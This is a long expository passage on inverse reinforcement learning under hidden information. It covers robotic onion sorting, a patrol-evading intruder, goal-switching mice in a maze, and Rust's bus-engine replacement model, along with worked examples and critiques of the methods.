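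For their main experiment, Suresh and Doshi recorded 12 demonstrations of a person sorting onions, with an average of four blocked steps each. They estimated that the software identifying the states and onions was wrong about 30 per cent of the time. A robot arm then sorted 50 imitation onions using the reward from each method. The EM method also had the observation model.

| Method | Blemished, in bin | Good, in bin | Good, left on belt | Blemished, left on belt |
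|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal MAP | 23 | 2 | 18 | 7 |
| EM | 16 | 10 | 15 | 9 |

With marginal MAP, 92 per cent of the onions in the bin belonged there, compared with 62 per cent with EM. The arm binned 77 per cent of the blemished onions with marginal MAP and 64 per cent with EM, a difference small enough to be chance. The trials also had different mixes of onions, with 30 blemished ones for marginal MAP and 25 for EM. Some of the mistakes may have come from the arm's vision rather than the reward it had learned. Marginal MAP learned more than ten times faster than EM on this task, although it was slightly slower on a small grid.

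Speed matters to the intruder because the guards keep walking while it calculates. Arora and colleagues therefore process each path as it arrives. Their method, incremental IRL, keeps a running average of the filled-in features:

new average = (old paths × old average + new paths × average over new paths) / (all paths)

The method starts EM from the weights it found last time and doesn't refill the old gaps with better weights. This saves time, but a bad early guess stays in the average until later paths outweigh it. In simulation, the method learned about as accurately as EM on the full record and up to four times faster.

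With a full view of the hallway, the incremental intruder reached its goal unseen in about 65 per cent of runs, while the batch version never exceeded 40 per cent at any level of visibility. Timeouts explain only part of the gap, because the batch version timed out in more than half its runs when it could see little but in only 10 per cent when it could see everything.

Arora and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the learned weights will probably explain the record almost as well as the true ones. The guarantee is weak in practice. Even with nothing hidden, six features and a discount that makes each step count 10 per cent less than the one before, the formula requires about four million paths for 95 per cent confidence that the log-likelihood is within 0.1 of the true weights'. The guarantee also covers only the likelihood, which is the same for the runner's two opposite preferences.

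### When the learner is wrong about its own sensor

With the methods so far, the learner must know how the demonstrator's actions change the state, and the methods that handle noise also require an observation model. If the observation model is wrong, the learner attributes some of the sensor's behaviour to the demonstrator. The table shows what the intruder would infer about the guard with two loops from the same record, in which 62 per cent of rounds sound loud.

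| Near rounds it expects to sound loud | Far rounds it expects to sound loud | Inferred share of near rounds | Inferred weight for near loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (correct) | 20% (correct) | 70% | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 70% | 30% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | −0.41 |

Every row fits the record perfectly, but the preference the intruder infers depends on how much it trusts its microphone. If it trusts the microphone too much, it mistakes some of the microphone's errors for variety in the guard's choices and infers too weak a preference, while too little trust leads it to infer too strong a preference. In the last row, the intruder tested the microphone on a day when a fan was running near the far loop, so it expects half of the far rounds to sound loud. It wrongly concludes that the guard prefers the far loop, so it waits to cross on the near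 side, where the guard goes on 70 per cent of its rounds.

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2021) lets the learner revise its observation model. In its example, a robot learning to sort onions in a busy warehouse has to tell the demonstrator's blue gripper from a passing worker's blue shirt. The demonstrator's path and a label identifying the source of each reading are both hidden, and the learner samples both, as in Gibbs sampling. When each action has only one possible result, the learner redraws the whole path at once, because the neighbouring steps would otherwise keep each step from changing.

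The observation model starts from counts of readings recorded in a cleared environment. The learner then adds the readings from the warehouse, weighted by how probable it thinks each state, action and source was. This lets it learn which reflections in a mirror behind the demonstrator go with which actions, so it can recognize those actions when something blocks the direct view.

In a test on a five-by-five grid, the learner received 40 readings per step, divided equally among the demonstrator and the other sources. When it treated every reading as the demonstrator's, its error was zero with no other sources but rose rapidly as their number grew. When it had rough guesses about the sources, it did nearly as well as a learner that knew the true paths, even with 13 other sources, when only about 3 of the 40 readings came from the demonstrator. In a simulated warehouse with three distracting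 sources, the method had a very low error after four demonstrations. The errors of the other methods that used the sensor readings did not fall with more demonstrations.

This kind of revision works only when the data contain something to check the observation model against. The onion sorter has the starting counts and the fixed order of the sorting steps. The intruder with the two loops has neither, so it couldn't tell which row of its table was right. Bogert and Doshi's learner also needs a complete list of what might cause misleading readings.

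### Measuring what is missing without an observation model

The 2026 method of Benac and colleagues doesn't require such a list, or assume that the learner knows how actions change the state. It searches for the smallest adjustment that makes the recorded actions look near-optimal. They first tested it on simulated travellers whose choice of left or right at a fork depended on something the learner couldn't see. Standard IRL predicted 68 per cent of actions correctly near the fork, and the adjustments raised this to 99.6 per cent. The average size of the adjustments was 1.2. It was about the same when one hidden fact determined the choice at two forks, but rose to 2.7 when each fork depended on a separate fact.

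They then used records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. When the learner saw only the time since the start of each stay, the adjustment had a size of 13.7. Adding variables that predicted little reduced it only to 13.6, while including all 14 clinical variables reduced it to 5.6. With all 14 included, the adjustment raised the share of treatments that the model matched from 63 to 89 per cent. Some improvement was inevitable, because the method can change up to 120 numbers per stay to fit the treatments. The fall from 13.7 to 5.6 is better evidence that the adjustment measures missing information, though the remaining 5.6 could reflect facts that doctors saw at the bedside or inconsistency in their decisions.

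## Mice whose current goal is hidden and changes

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let mice roam for seven hours in a dark, branching maze with 127 junctions and dead ends. Ten thirsty mice could get water from a port at one dead end, at most once every 90 seconds. Ten others were not thirsty and had no port. A mouse chose a direction about 2,000 times an hour. The recordings contain every step but don't show whether a mouse was looking for water, exploring or heading home. Unlike a taxi driver, who has one destination per trip, a mouse may change its goal several times in one recording.

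### One intention per path

The problem is simpler when each demonstrator keeps one goal for a whole path. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, give the learner a pile of paths and a number of intentions, K, but not the intention behind each path. They use EM, with the intention as the hidden variable. The E-step computes the probability that path i came from intention j:

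P(intention j | path i) ∝ ρⱼ × the product, over the steps of path i, of P(action | state, θⱼ)

Here ρⱼ is the share of paths with intention j, and θⱼ is the vector of reward weights for that intention. The M-step sets each ρⱼ to the average, over all paths, of the probability that a path has intention j. It then runs ordinary IRL on all the paths once for each intention, weighting each path by that probability.

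On each path through an invented maze, a mouse passes ten similar forks and at each one turns towards the water or towards home. It turns towards the water 8 times on path 1 and 3 times on path 2. The mouse has two possible intentions, A and B. Each has a single weight θ for turning towards the water, so the probability of that turn is σ(θ). The learner starts by guessing that A and B are equally common, and that the mouse turns towards the water 60 per cent of the time under A and 40 per cent under B.

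Path 1 is then 1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4 times more probable under A than under B, which gives A a probability of 0.919. Path 2 is 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 times less probable under A, which gives 0.165. The M-step computes A's new share of water turns as

(0.919 × 8 + 0.165 × 3) / (0.919 × 10 + 0.165 × 10) ≈ 0.724

B's share, from the remaining probabilities, is 0.344. The new weights are log(0.724/0.276) ≈ 0.96 for A and −0.65 for B.

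| | Path 1 has intention A | Path 2 has intention A | Water turns under A | Water turns under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| After one round | 92% | 16% | 72% | 34% |
| After two rounds | 99% | 3% | 79% | 31% |

The shares of turns toward water settle close to 80 and 30 per cent. A learner that pooled the paths would find that 55 per cent of turns were toward water and infer a weight of 0.2, which describes a mouse that hardly cares where it goes. EM would reach the same weight if it started with identical weights for A and B, because each path would be equally probable under both and the M-step would keep the two weights identical.

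Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on 12 paths across a small grid with puddles. Five came from a demonstrator who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. They set K to 5, and EM returned two distinct policies and three copies, which the researchers matched to the demonstrators by hand. After one round, EM gave a probability of 0.3 that one path came from the puddle-avoider. The path came from the other demonstrator, but either could have produced it.

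In another experiment, a person imitated four kinds of driver in a simulator, including one who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road. The learner then watched a new stretch of that driver's behaviour and chose actions using an average of the inferred rewards, each weighted by its probability given that stretch. This earned more reward than using the new stretch alone or pooling all the drivers' data as if they shared one reward.

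### A goal that changes along the way

If a thirsty mouse drinks and then goes home, neither goal explains its whole path. The usual remedy is to model the mouse's goals as a hidden Markov chain. The mouse has one goal at each step, and the probability of its next goal depends on its current one. The learner must then infer the rewards, the switching probabilities and the goal at every step.

With three goals and 500 steps there are 3⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of goals, a number with 239 digits. The forward-backward algorithm avoids listing them. Its forward pass computes the joint probability of the record so far and each current goal:

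F(t, j) = P(action at t | goal j) × the sum over i of F(t−1, i) × P(goal changes from i to j)

At the first step, the sum is replaced by the probability of starting with goal j. The backward pass starts with B = 1 at the last step and computes the probability of the rest of the record given each current goal:

B(t, i) = the sum over j of P(goal changes from i to j) × P(action at t+1 | goal j) × B(t+1, j)

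The probability of goal i at step t, given the whole path, is proportional to F(t, i) × B(t, i). Each pass multiplies by a switching probability only nine times per step, or about 4,500 times in all.

Suppose a mouse turns towards the water 80 per cent of the time when it wants water and 30 per cent of the time when it wants to go home. It is equally likely to start with either goal, and it keeps its goal from one fork to the next with probability 0.9. The mouse turns towards the water, then towards home, then towards the water again. Taken alone, the middle turn gives a 22 per cent chance that the mouse wanted water then. The forward pass includes the first turn and raises this to 38 per cent. The backward pass adds the third turn and raises it to 57 per cent, so the middle turn was more likely a slip than a change of goal. If the third turn had also been towards home, the probability would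 have been 19 per cent.

The M-step refits each goal's reward, weighting every step by these probabilities. It estimates the chance of changing from goal i to goal j as the expected number of such changes divided by the expected number of steps spent on goal i. As with the unseen grips, each round improves the fit, but the procedure may end at a local optimum.

### Four methods in the same maze

The first method applied to the maze in this line of work does not use a chain. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), add up several "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every place in the maze:

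reward of place s at time t = the sum over k of weightₖ(t) × mapₖ(s)

The weights drift gradually, so a mouse can be partly thirsty and partly inclined to go home. All paths share the same weights at a given time, so they must follow a similar course, and the researchers used a clustering program to select ones that did. For the thirsty mice, home became more rewarding than the water about six seconds into a path.

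*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) applies a hidden Markov chain to the same selected paths. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies its method, SWIRL, to far longer stretches of the recordings. SWIRL lets the chance of switching depend on where the mouse is, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet) did earlier. It also lets the reward depend on where the mouse has just been.

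| Method | Paths | Goals reported | Prediction of held-out paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic IRL (Ashwood and colleagues) | 200 from thirsty mice, 207 from the others | Water and home; explore and home | Better than two maximum entropy methods with one fixed reward |
| Inverse Q-learning with a chain (Zhu and colleagues) | The same | "Thirsty" and "tired"; "exploring" and "tired" | Better than dynamic IRL; for thirsty mice, clearly better with more than one goal |
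| SWIRL (Ke and colleagues) | 238 of 500 steps each, from thirsty mice | Water, home and explore | Better than maximum entropy IRL with one reward, and than versions without history |

Three groups using different methods found that a single fixed reward is inadequate, which is fairly strong evidence. It is harder to say how goals change. Zhu and colleagues conclude from their better predictions that mice switch goals abruptly. But their method also fits rewards differently, and in a simulation it predicted better than dynamic IRL even when both methods were limited to one goal, so some of its advantage in the maze may not come from switching. When they ran dynamic IRL, extra maps helped only slightly with the thirsty mice and not at all with the others. They also ran their own method from ten random starts and kept the run that did best on the held-out paths, which makes its score on those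 paths somewhat too favourable.

A further difficulty with the "exploring" goal is that the method assumes a goal will last forever when it computes how a mouse would pursue it. But for the mice that weren't thirsty, the fitted two-goal chain was more likely to leave "exploring" at the next step than to stay in it. A spell of exploring therefore lasted fewer than two steps on average, which is too short for a plan.

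A fourth method, by Sheng and colleagues, replaces the chain with a small neural network that takes the path as input and outputs a probability for each goal. The network can store more than the current goal, so it can represent a mouse that gives up after several disappointments. On SWIRL's 238 paths, the method's average held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms, the two methods gave the mouse's actual moves typical probabilities of 52 and 48 per cent, respectively.

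However, the comparison may be unfair. In the maze experiment, the network's input at each step includes the move the mouse made at that step. If the score uses the network's output directly, it measures how well the network predicts a move it was already given. With four goals, each favouring a different one of the four possible moves everywhere in the maze, the network could score almost perfectly by choosing the goal that matched the move, without learning anything about how mice behave. SWIRL's score comes from the forward pass, which predicts each move from earlier ones.

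### Choosing and naming the goals

All these methods need someone to decide how many goals to look for. Zhu and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes extra parameters, and it favoured two goals for each group of mice. Ke and colleagues tried two to five and reported three, because a fourth mainly split "explore" into two similar maps. Sheng and colleagues also reported three, but their held-out score kept rising:

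| Number of goals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-likelihood | −0.871 | −0.760 | −0.646 | −0.587 | −0.546 | −0.521 |

The researchers also applied the method to recordings of people operating a robot arm, and the score again kept rising as the number of goals increased to six. They showed the results for four goals, which they named approach, grasp, carry and idle, because with more goals the segments became too short to name. This is a sensible way to produce a readable summary, but it means the number of goals partly reflects what the researchers could name.

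Letting the reward vary over time also makes the inferred reward less certain. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that several time-varying rewards may fit equally well at every step, and proposes preferring explanations with few switches. Sheng and colleagues penalize rapid switching in the maze, so the long, tidy segments they found are partly a result of the penalty.

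Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a prior that allows new reward functions to be added as needed to fit the data, so the number need not be fixed in advance. Zhu and colleagues object that such models often create redundant goals and switch rapidly among them. They prefer to let researchers choose how finely to divide behaviour. This is reasonable if the goals are meant to describe behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that a mouse has exactly the chosen number of motives.

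Researchers also name the goals only after the algorithm has returned its numbered reward maps, when a person looks at one and calls it "thirst". Ashwood and colleagues and Ke and colleagues use "home" for a map that rewards the mouse for going to the entrance. Zhu and colleagues call the corresponding goal "tired", although nobody measured tiredness. The mouse might instead go to the entrance because it feels safer there.

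In another experiment, researchers recorded dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, while mice wandered around an empty arena. SWIRL divided the mice's behaviour into five goals, and Ke and colleagues used the dopamine recordings as an outside check on the rewards it inferred. The correlations with dopamine were 0.48, 0.40, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.04, which give some support to two of the goals and very little to the weakest.

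### Wanting water or knowing where it is

Even with the right number of goals, a learner can mistake a change in what the mouse knows for a change in what it wants. Suppose a mouse is equally thirsty all day. Before finding the water port, it takes the turn towards the port half the time, and afterwards 90 per cent of the time. A model with two goals and fixed knowledge will fit a weight of 0 to the early steps and log 9 ≈ 2.2 to the later ones. An analyst might well name these goals "exploring" and "thirsty", and conclude that the mouse became thirsty just when it learned where the water was.

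Mice learn this quickly. Rosenberg and colleagues found that mice could make the right sequence of turns to the port after only ten rewards, and that many improved suddenly from one minute to the next. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) used a maze they could rearrange in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, and their modelling suggests that much of the learning happens before the first reward. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, mice took fewer unnecessary steps with experience in each of four mazes.

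Ashwood and colleagues' clustering left out roughly the first 25 paths of each mouse, which removes much of this problem for them and for Zhu and colleagues, who used the same paths. Ke and colleagues rely on the finding that mice took the best route to the water within the first hour. But their 238 paths contain 119,000 steps, close to the 140,000 or so that ten mice would make in seven hours at 2,000 choices an hour, so their data probably include much of the learning period. They also found that their model predicted the mice better when the reward depended on three or four recent places instead of two, and suggest that the mice may not have known the whole maze.

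Besides learning the layout, a mouse may learn when the water port is dry. Under SWIRL's "explore" goal, leaving the port is worth 1.0 and staying there is worth 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ke and colleagues attribute this to the port's 90-second delay. A mouse that has just drunk may leave because it knows the port is dry, even if water is all it wants. But the model includes only the mouse's current and previous places, not the time since its last drink, so it represents this knowledge as a preference for leaving. If the experimenters made the port give water on every visit, the inferred reward would still predict leaving, while a thirsty mouse that discovered the change would probably stay.

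The same question applies to Zhu and colleagues' second experiment. Mice chose between two water spouts, only one of which worked, and the experimenters swapped them once a mouse was choosing well. The researchers used a model with three goals, although one with two fitted about as well, and called one of the goals "exploration". Under this goal, which appeared mostly just after a swap, the mouse switched spouts whether or not its last choice had produced water. The model's state contained only the last three choices and their results. A mouse that always wanted water, but had become unsure which spout worked, could also behave differently after a swap.

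Comparing the two groups of mice in the maze doesn't settle whether the goal called "thirsty" reflects thirst, because the mice that weren't thirsty also had no water port. A better test would use thirsty mice that already know the maze and give half of them a drink before they go in. That would change how much they want water without changing what they know about the route. Moving the port would make that knowledge out of date without changing their thirst. If the model assigned the "thirsty" goal to less of the mice's time after a drink, the name would have some support. If the goal disappeared when the port moved and returned once the mice had found the port again, it would reflect their knowledge as well as their thirst.

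## Bus engines: private knowledge in economists' models of choice

Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin, regularly had to decide whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it. John Rust, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, met him while commuting by bus, according to *4.4 Rust 1987*, a section of an online textbook. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) uses Zurcher's decisions to infer what wear and replacement cost him. Economists call this a dynamic discrete choice problem because someone repeatedly picks from a short list of options, and each choice affects the situations they face later. As Rawat and Rust explain, it is the same problem as IRL, and economists began working on it more than ten years before IRL researchers did.

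In the model, the state is an engine's mileage. Keeping the engine brings maintenance costs that depend on mileage, while replacing it costs a fixed amount and resets the mileage to zero. If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine as soon as it reached a certain mileage. Shum, in *Lecture notes*, points out that such a model can't explain why Zurcher would replace one engine at 20,000 miles and keep another. Even one such pair of decisions would have zero probability, whatever the costs. The mileages at which Zurcher actually replaced engines varied widely.

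Rust's explanation was that Zurcher knew more than the mileage. For example, a mechanic might have told him that an engine was burning oil, or the workshop might have been full that week.

### From a fixed rule to softmax choice

Rust added a private shock to the reward for each option. Zurcher sees the shocks before he chooses, but the analyst never sees them. He picks the option with the highest sum of Q and the shock, where Q is the option's value apart from the shock. His rule is still deterministic, but his choices look random to anyone who sees only the mileage.

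Softmax choice follows if the shocks are independent and have an extreme-value distribution, which means that the probability of a shock below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Suppose the shock to option a is x. Option a is then the best one if the shock to every other option b is below x + Q(a) − Q(b). Multiplying these probabilities together and averaging over x gives

P(a) = ∫ e⁻ˣ exp(−c e⁻ˣ) dx = 1/c, where c = the sum over all options b of exp(Q(b) − Q(a))

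and 1/c is the softmax formula. If keeping an engine is worth 1 unit more than replacing it, Zurcher replaces it 27 per cent of the time. He does so exactly when the shock in favour of replacing it exceeds the shock in favour of keeping it by more than 1.

He also has to look ahead. He doesn't know next month's shocks, but he knows he will see them before he chooses. If the shocks average zero, the average value of the best option, V(s), is the log-sum of the Q values. This gives the soft Bellman equation, which maximum causal entropy IRL also uses, except that economists multiply the value of the next state by a number between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less. The documentation of econirl, a software package, reports a 2026 test on simulated buses in which maximum causal entropy IRL recovered the costs on the same scale as the economists' methods did. Mileage was the only state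 in that test, so the test doesn't show what happens when something else about a bus lasts from month to month.

Rust fitted the costs with an algorithm he called nested fixed point. An inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for one set of costs, and an outer loop adjusts the costs to make Zurcher's decisions more probable. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, replicated the 12 original estimates and the six main tests of whether Zurcher looked ahead. He found discrepancies in how Rust and later archives had processed the data, but they changed the results only modestly.

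### Information or a taste for entropy?

The two fields interpret the randomness in these equations differently. If keeping and replacing an engine have the same Q, the log-sum is log 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than that Q. For Rust, this difference is the value of private information, because Zurcher sees the shocks and takes the better option. In the machine-learning version, the demonstrator receives a bonus equal to the entropy of its policy, and the entropy of an even split is also log 2. Rawat and Rust show that the two quantities are equal in general.

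We therefore can't determine from records of mileage and choices which interpretation is right, although it matters for some decisions. Suppose the bus company considers replacing Zurcher's judgement with a coin toss whenever the two options have equal Q. If he has private information, the company loses 0.69 units on each such decision. If he just likes entropy, it loses nothing, because his choices were already coin tosses. The company could find out by logging the mechanics' reports. If he was acting on the reports, including them would make his choices more predictable. Otherwise, his choices would look as random as before.

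Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people would care about the entropy of their own policies. That is a fair objection to entropy as a description of a person's motives, but the 2010 derivation of causal entropy IRL doesn't rely on that description. It uses entropy to keep the learner from assuming more than the recorded averages require. This use of entropy doesn't explain why the choices vary, so it gives no grounds for counting the 0.69 as a benefit to Zurcher.

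Softmax choice has other interpretations. Matějka and McKay derived it from the cost of acquiring information, with entropy measuring the cost, though Rawat and Rust note that this model covers a single choice rather than a sequence. An early Bayesian method treats the randomness as error. It uses softmax for the current choice but an ordinary maximum for future values, as if the demonstrator expected to make no mistakes later.

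### When a bad engine stays bad

Rust's equations also require conditional independence, which means that, given the mileage, this month's shocks are unrelated to last month's and don't affect how mileage builds up. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say that economists make it to keep the computation manageable. It is reasonable when the shock is a workshop that happens to be full this week, but not when it is an engine that burns oil, since the engine will probably burn oil next month too.

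Suppose half of a fleet's engines are bad. In every period, the superintendent replaces each bad engine with probability 0.5 and each good one with probability 0.1, whatever its age. The learner can't tell which engines are bad and follows each one until the superintendent replaces it.

| Period | Bad engines among those left | Bad engines replaced | Good engines replaced | All engines replaced |
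|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 36% | 50% | 10% | 24% |
| 3 | 24% | 50% | 10% | 19% |
| 4 | 15% | 50% | 10% | 16% |

The overall rate falls even though no engine's own rate changes, because the bad engines are replaced first and the remaining set gets better. But a learner that attributes all the variation to independent shocks has to explain the fall by age. If it ignores the future, it infers that each period of wear makes an engine about 0.29 units more attractive to keep. A learner that assumes wear is harmful could only conclude that wear matters less as engines get older.

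The error arises because the private information persists. If every engine had an even chance of being bad in each period, regardless of its past, the superintendent would still know just as much more than the learner, but the overall rate would stay at 30 per cent and the learner would correctly find that age has no effect.

This selection can also hide real wear. Suppose wear raises the odds of replacing any engine by 35 per cent each period. The superintendent then replaces 50, 57 and 65 per cent of the bad engines in successive periods, and 10, 13 and 17 per cent of the good ones. The overall rate still falls, from 30 to 29 to 27 per cent. A learner with this record would think age hardly mattered, and a company that relied on that conclusion to keep engines longer would face higher repair bills than it expected.

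Economists call a lasting private trait of this kind persistent unobserved heterogeneity. It is a central concern in labour economics, where people who stay in a job, or stay out of work, often differ from those who have left in ways the analyst can't see.

### Refitting by hidden type

The usual remedy is to assume a small number of hidden types and fit separate choice probabilities for each. In the fleet, an engine replaced in the first period has an 83 per cent chance of being bad, and one still running after three periods has a 15 per cent chance of being bad. If the learner counts each engine as part bad and part good in these proportions, the replacement rate is 50 per cent for bad engines and 10 per cent for good ones in every period, and the apparent effect of age disappears.

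The learner doesn't know these probabilities at the start, so it estimates them with EM, as it did with the intentions behind the mice's paths. In 2003 Arcidiacono and Jones published an algorithm that *Assignment 5*, a university exercise by Yoganarasimhan, describes as an EM loop over Rust's nested fixed point. This takes a lot of computation when the superintendent is forward-looking, because the learner has to solve the soft Bellman equation again for each type, for every trial set of costs in every round.

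A shortcut makes this much cheaper. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller had shown in 1993 that choice probabilities reveal differences in value. Softmax choice means that P(replace | s) = exp(Q(s, replace) − V(s)), and therefore

V(s) = Q(s, replace) − log P(replace | s)

Replacing the engine costs the same at any mileage and always leads to a new engine, so Q(s, replace) is the same at every mileage and cancels when the learner compares two mileages. Suppose that, for one type of bus, the superintendent will replace the engine next month with probability 0.2 if he keeps it now, and with probability 0.02 if he fits a new one now. Next month, the old engine would then be worth log 0.2 − log 0.02 ≈ 2.3 units less than the new one. The learner gets this figure by counting choices, without solving the Bellman equation.

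The shortcut requires the choice probabilities of a single type, but the learner can't see which type each bus is. Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity*, use the shortcut inside EM. In each round, the learner calculates the probability that each bus belongs to each type, uses these probabilities as weights to estimate each type's choice probabilities, and then refits the costs.

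They tested it on a simulated version of Rust's problem. *Arcidiacono and Miller (2011, Ecta)*, a tutorial, gives a simplified form of the rewards:

reward for keeping = θ₀ + θ₁ × min(mileage, 25) + θ₂ × s

reward for replacing = 0

Here s is the hidden trait. Each bus also had a permanent route characteristic visible to the learner. The researchers simulated each bus for 30 periods, starting with a new engine, but fitted the model to only the last 20, as described in their *Supplement to "Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models"*. A bus that already has a high mileage when the record begins is more likely to be of the type whose engines the superintendent keeps, for the same reason that only 24 per cent of the fleet's engines were bad by the third period. They therefore let the starting probability of each type depend on the first recorded mileage, since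 assuming an even split would have repeated the original mistake on a smaller scale.

Arcidiacono and Miller report that the method did well in computing time and precision. The simulation favoured it, because the buses did have two types and followed the model the learner was fitting. The method may reach several solutions. Arcidiacono and Miller prove that the one with the highest likelihood approaches the true values as the number of buses grows, provided the data identify the model. The ball-sorting researchers made the opposite choice and kept the solution with the highest entropy.

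The same method works when the hidden trait changes, as the mice's goals did. In another of their simulations, firms enter and leave markets in which a hidden state follows a Markov chain. An earlier version, *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2007), simulates students deciding whether to stay in school and whether to use drugs. The students don't know how much they will enjoy drugs until they try them, so at first they know no more than the learner does. The estimates were similar to those from full maximum likelihood and almost as precise.

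Finding the types doesn't show what trait distinguishes them. The bus model assumes that the reward for replacing an engine is zero, so θ₂ measures only how the trait changes the difference between the two options. A bus that costs 1 unit more per period to run leads to the same choices as a bus whose engine is 1 unit cheaper to replace. A company deciding which buses to sell would need to know which of these two kinds it had.

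Fox, Kim and colleagues, in *A simple estimator for the distribution of random coefficients*, avoid EM by using linear regression with constraints. In the fleet example, the learner could list possible replacement rates in advance, say every tenth from 0 to 1, and estimate only the share of engines with each rate. The predicted proportions are then linear in the shares, so fitting the shares by least squares is a convex problem. But the true rates may fall between the listed ones, and a long list has more unknown shares than a short record can determine.

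### How long a record has to be

With the fleet, three periods are enough to recover the two types, provided that each type's rate stays constant. The shares of engines still running after each period are 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427. If there are two types, each with its own probability q of keeping an engine, then both values of q satisfy an equation q² = aq + b, and the shares must follow the same pattern:

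0.53 = 0.7a + b

0.427 = 0.53a + 0.7b

The solution is a = 1.4 and b = −0.45, which gives q = 0.5 and q = 0.9. Since 70 per cent of engines survive the first period, half must be of each type.

Two periods would not be enough. A fleet with 20 per cent very bad engines, replaced with probability 0.7, and 80 per cent fairly good ones, replaced with probability 0.2, also has overall rates of 30 and 24 per cent. The rates first differ in the third period, when they are 22 per cent for this fleet and 19 per cent for the earlier one. That difference is small. If the record covered 62 engines, the number of buses in Shum's account of Rust's data, about 33 would still be running by then, and the expected number of replacements would be 7.1 for this fleet and 6.4 for the earlier one.

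A fourth period lets the learner check the number of types. If there are two types, the fourth period's rate must be 15.9 per cent. If there are more than two and the first three rates are the same, it must be lower. Each additional type adds two unknowns, a share and a rate, so the learner needs two more periods to recover it.

This all depends on the rates being constant. If the learner allows the rate to change freely with age, a single type whose rate falls from 30 to 24 to 19 per cent fits the record perfectly, no matter how many engines the record contains. To tell this apart from two types, the learner needs repeated choices about the same thing. Suppose the trait belongs to the bus rather than the engine, perhaps because the bus runs on a hilly route, so the trait remains after each replacement. If all buses were alike, the superintendent would replace the engine of a given bus in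 two successive periods 9 per cent of the time. With the two types he does so 13 per cent of the time, because a bus that has just needed a new engine is more likely to be a bad one.

Three periods are again enough, even if each type's rate changes between periods. The eight possible sequences of choices give seven independent proportions, which match the seven unknowns, one share and six rates. The solution is unique, except for which type the learner calls "bad", as long as both types exist and their rates differ from each other in every period. If the types behave alike in one of the three periods, that period gives no information about type, and the learner has only two informative periods left.

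These calculations also assume that, within a type, one choice has no effect on the next, which may be false. The superintendent might replace engines in runs because he has a mechanic on hand. A single type of bus with a 43 per cent chance of replacement just after a replacement, and 24 per cent otherwise, would match the fleet's first two periods exactly. The predictions differ slightly in the third period. After two replacements in a row, the chance of another is 48 per cent with two types and still 43 per cent with one. The learner therefore needs a longer record when earlier choices may affect later ones. If it allows each choice to depend on the entire history in any way, no record is long enough, because a single type can then reproduce any pattern.

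The number of options also limits what the learner can find out. With two options and two periods, the record is a table of four proportions. Two types can reproduce any such table, so the learner could not detect a third. Recording choices at many mileages helps, but only if the types respond to mileage differently.

### Where the two fields stand

Economists and machine-learning researchers now use much the same model for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict the effects of untried policies. One team inferred the preferences of Danish car owners under the country's very high tax on new cars, then calculated the effect of cutting that tax and raising the tax on petrol. Machine-learning researchers want a reward that will train a machine to behave well, and they work on a larger scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of learned route preferences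 from 110 million Google Maps trips, using 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Both fields still face the problem that a reward can fit the observed choices perfectly and be wrong. For any record of choices, a learner can set the reward for each action in each state to the logarithm of its observed probability. If Zurcher replaces an engine 30 per cent of the time in some state, replacing it earns log 0.3 and keeping it earns log 0.7. The log-sum-exp of these rewards is zero, as it is in every state, so the value of future states drops out of the Bellman equation and softmax choice returns the observed probabilities. If the company moved its buses to shorter routes, where miles build up more slowly, a superintendent who looked ahead would probably change his decisions, but this reward would predict the same choices at each mileage.

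Economists usually exclude such answers by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state, as the bus simulation did for replacement. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can fit the data perfectly and still predict wrongly in new situations. Some settings have a natural choice for the known reward. In a 2026 study of people reading serialized fiction, Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. They used neural networks to represent the text of the chapters and allowed for hidden differences between readers.

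Researchers are also trying to relax the assumptions about private information. Some Bayesian methods simulate the hidden variables along with the other unknowns, which allows shocks that persist or don't have an extreme-value distribution. Kalouptsidi and co-authors present estimators that don't require the analyst to observe or model everything the chooser knows, and apply them to the working hours of New York taxi drivers.

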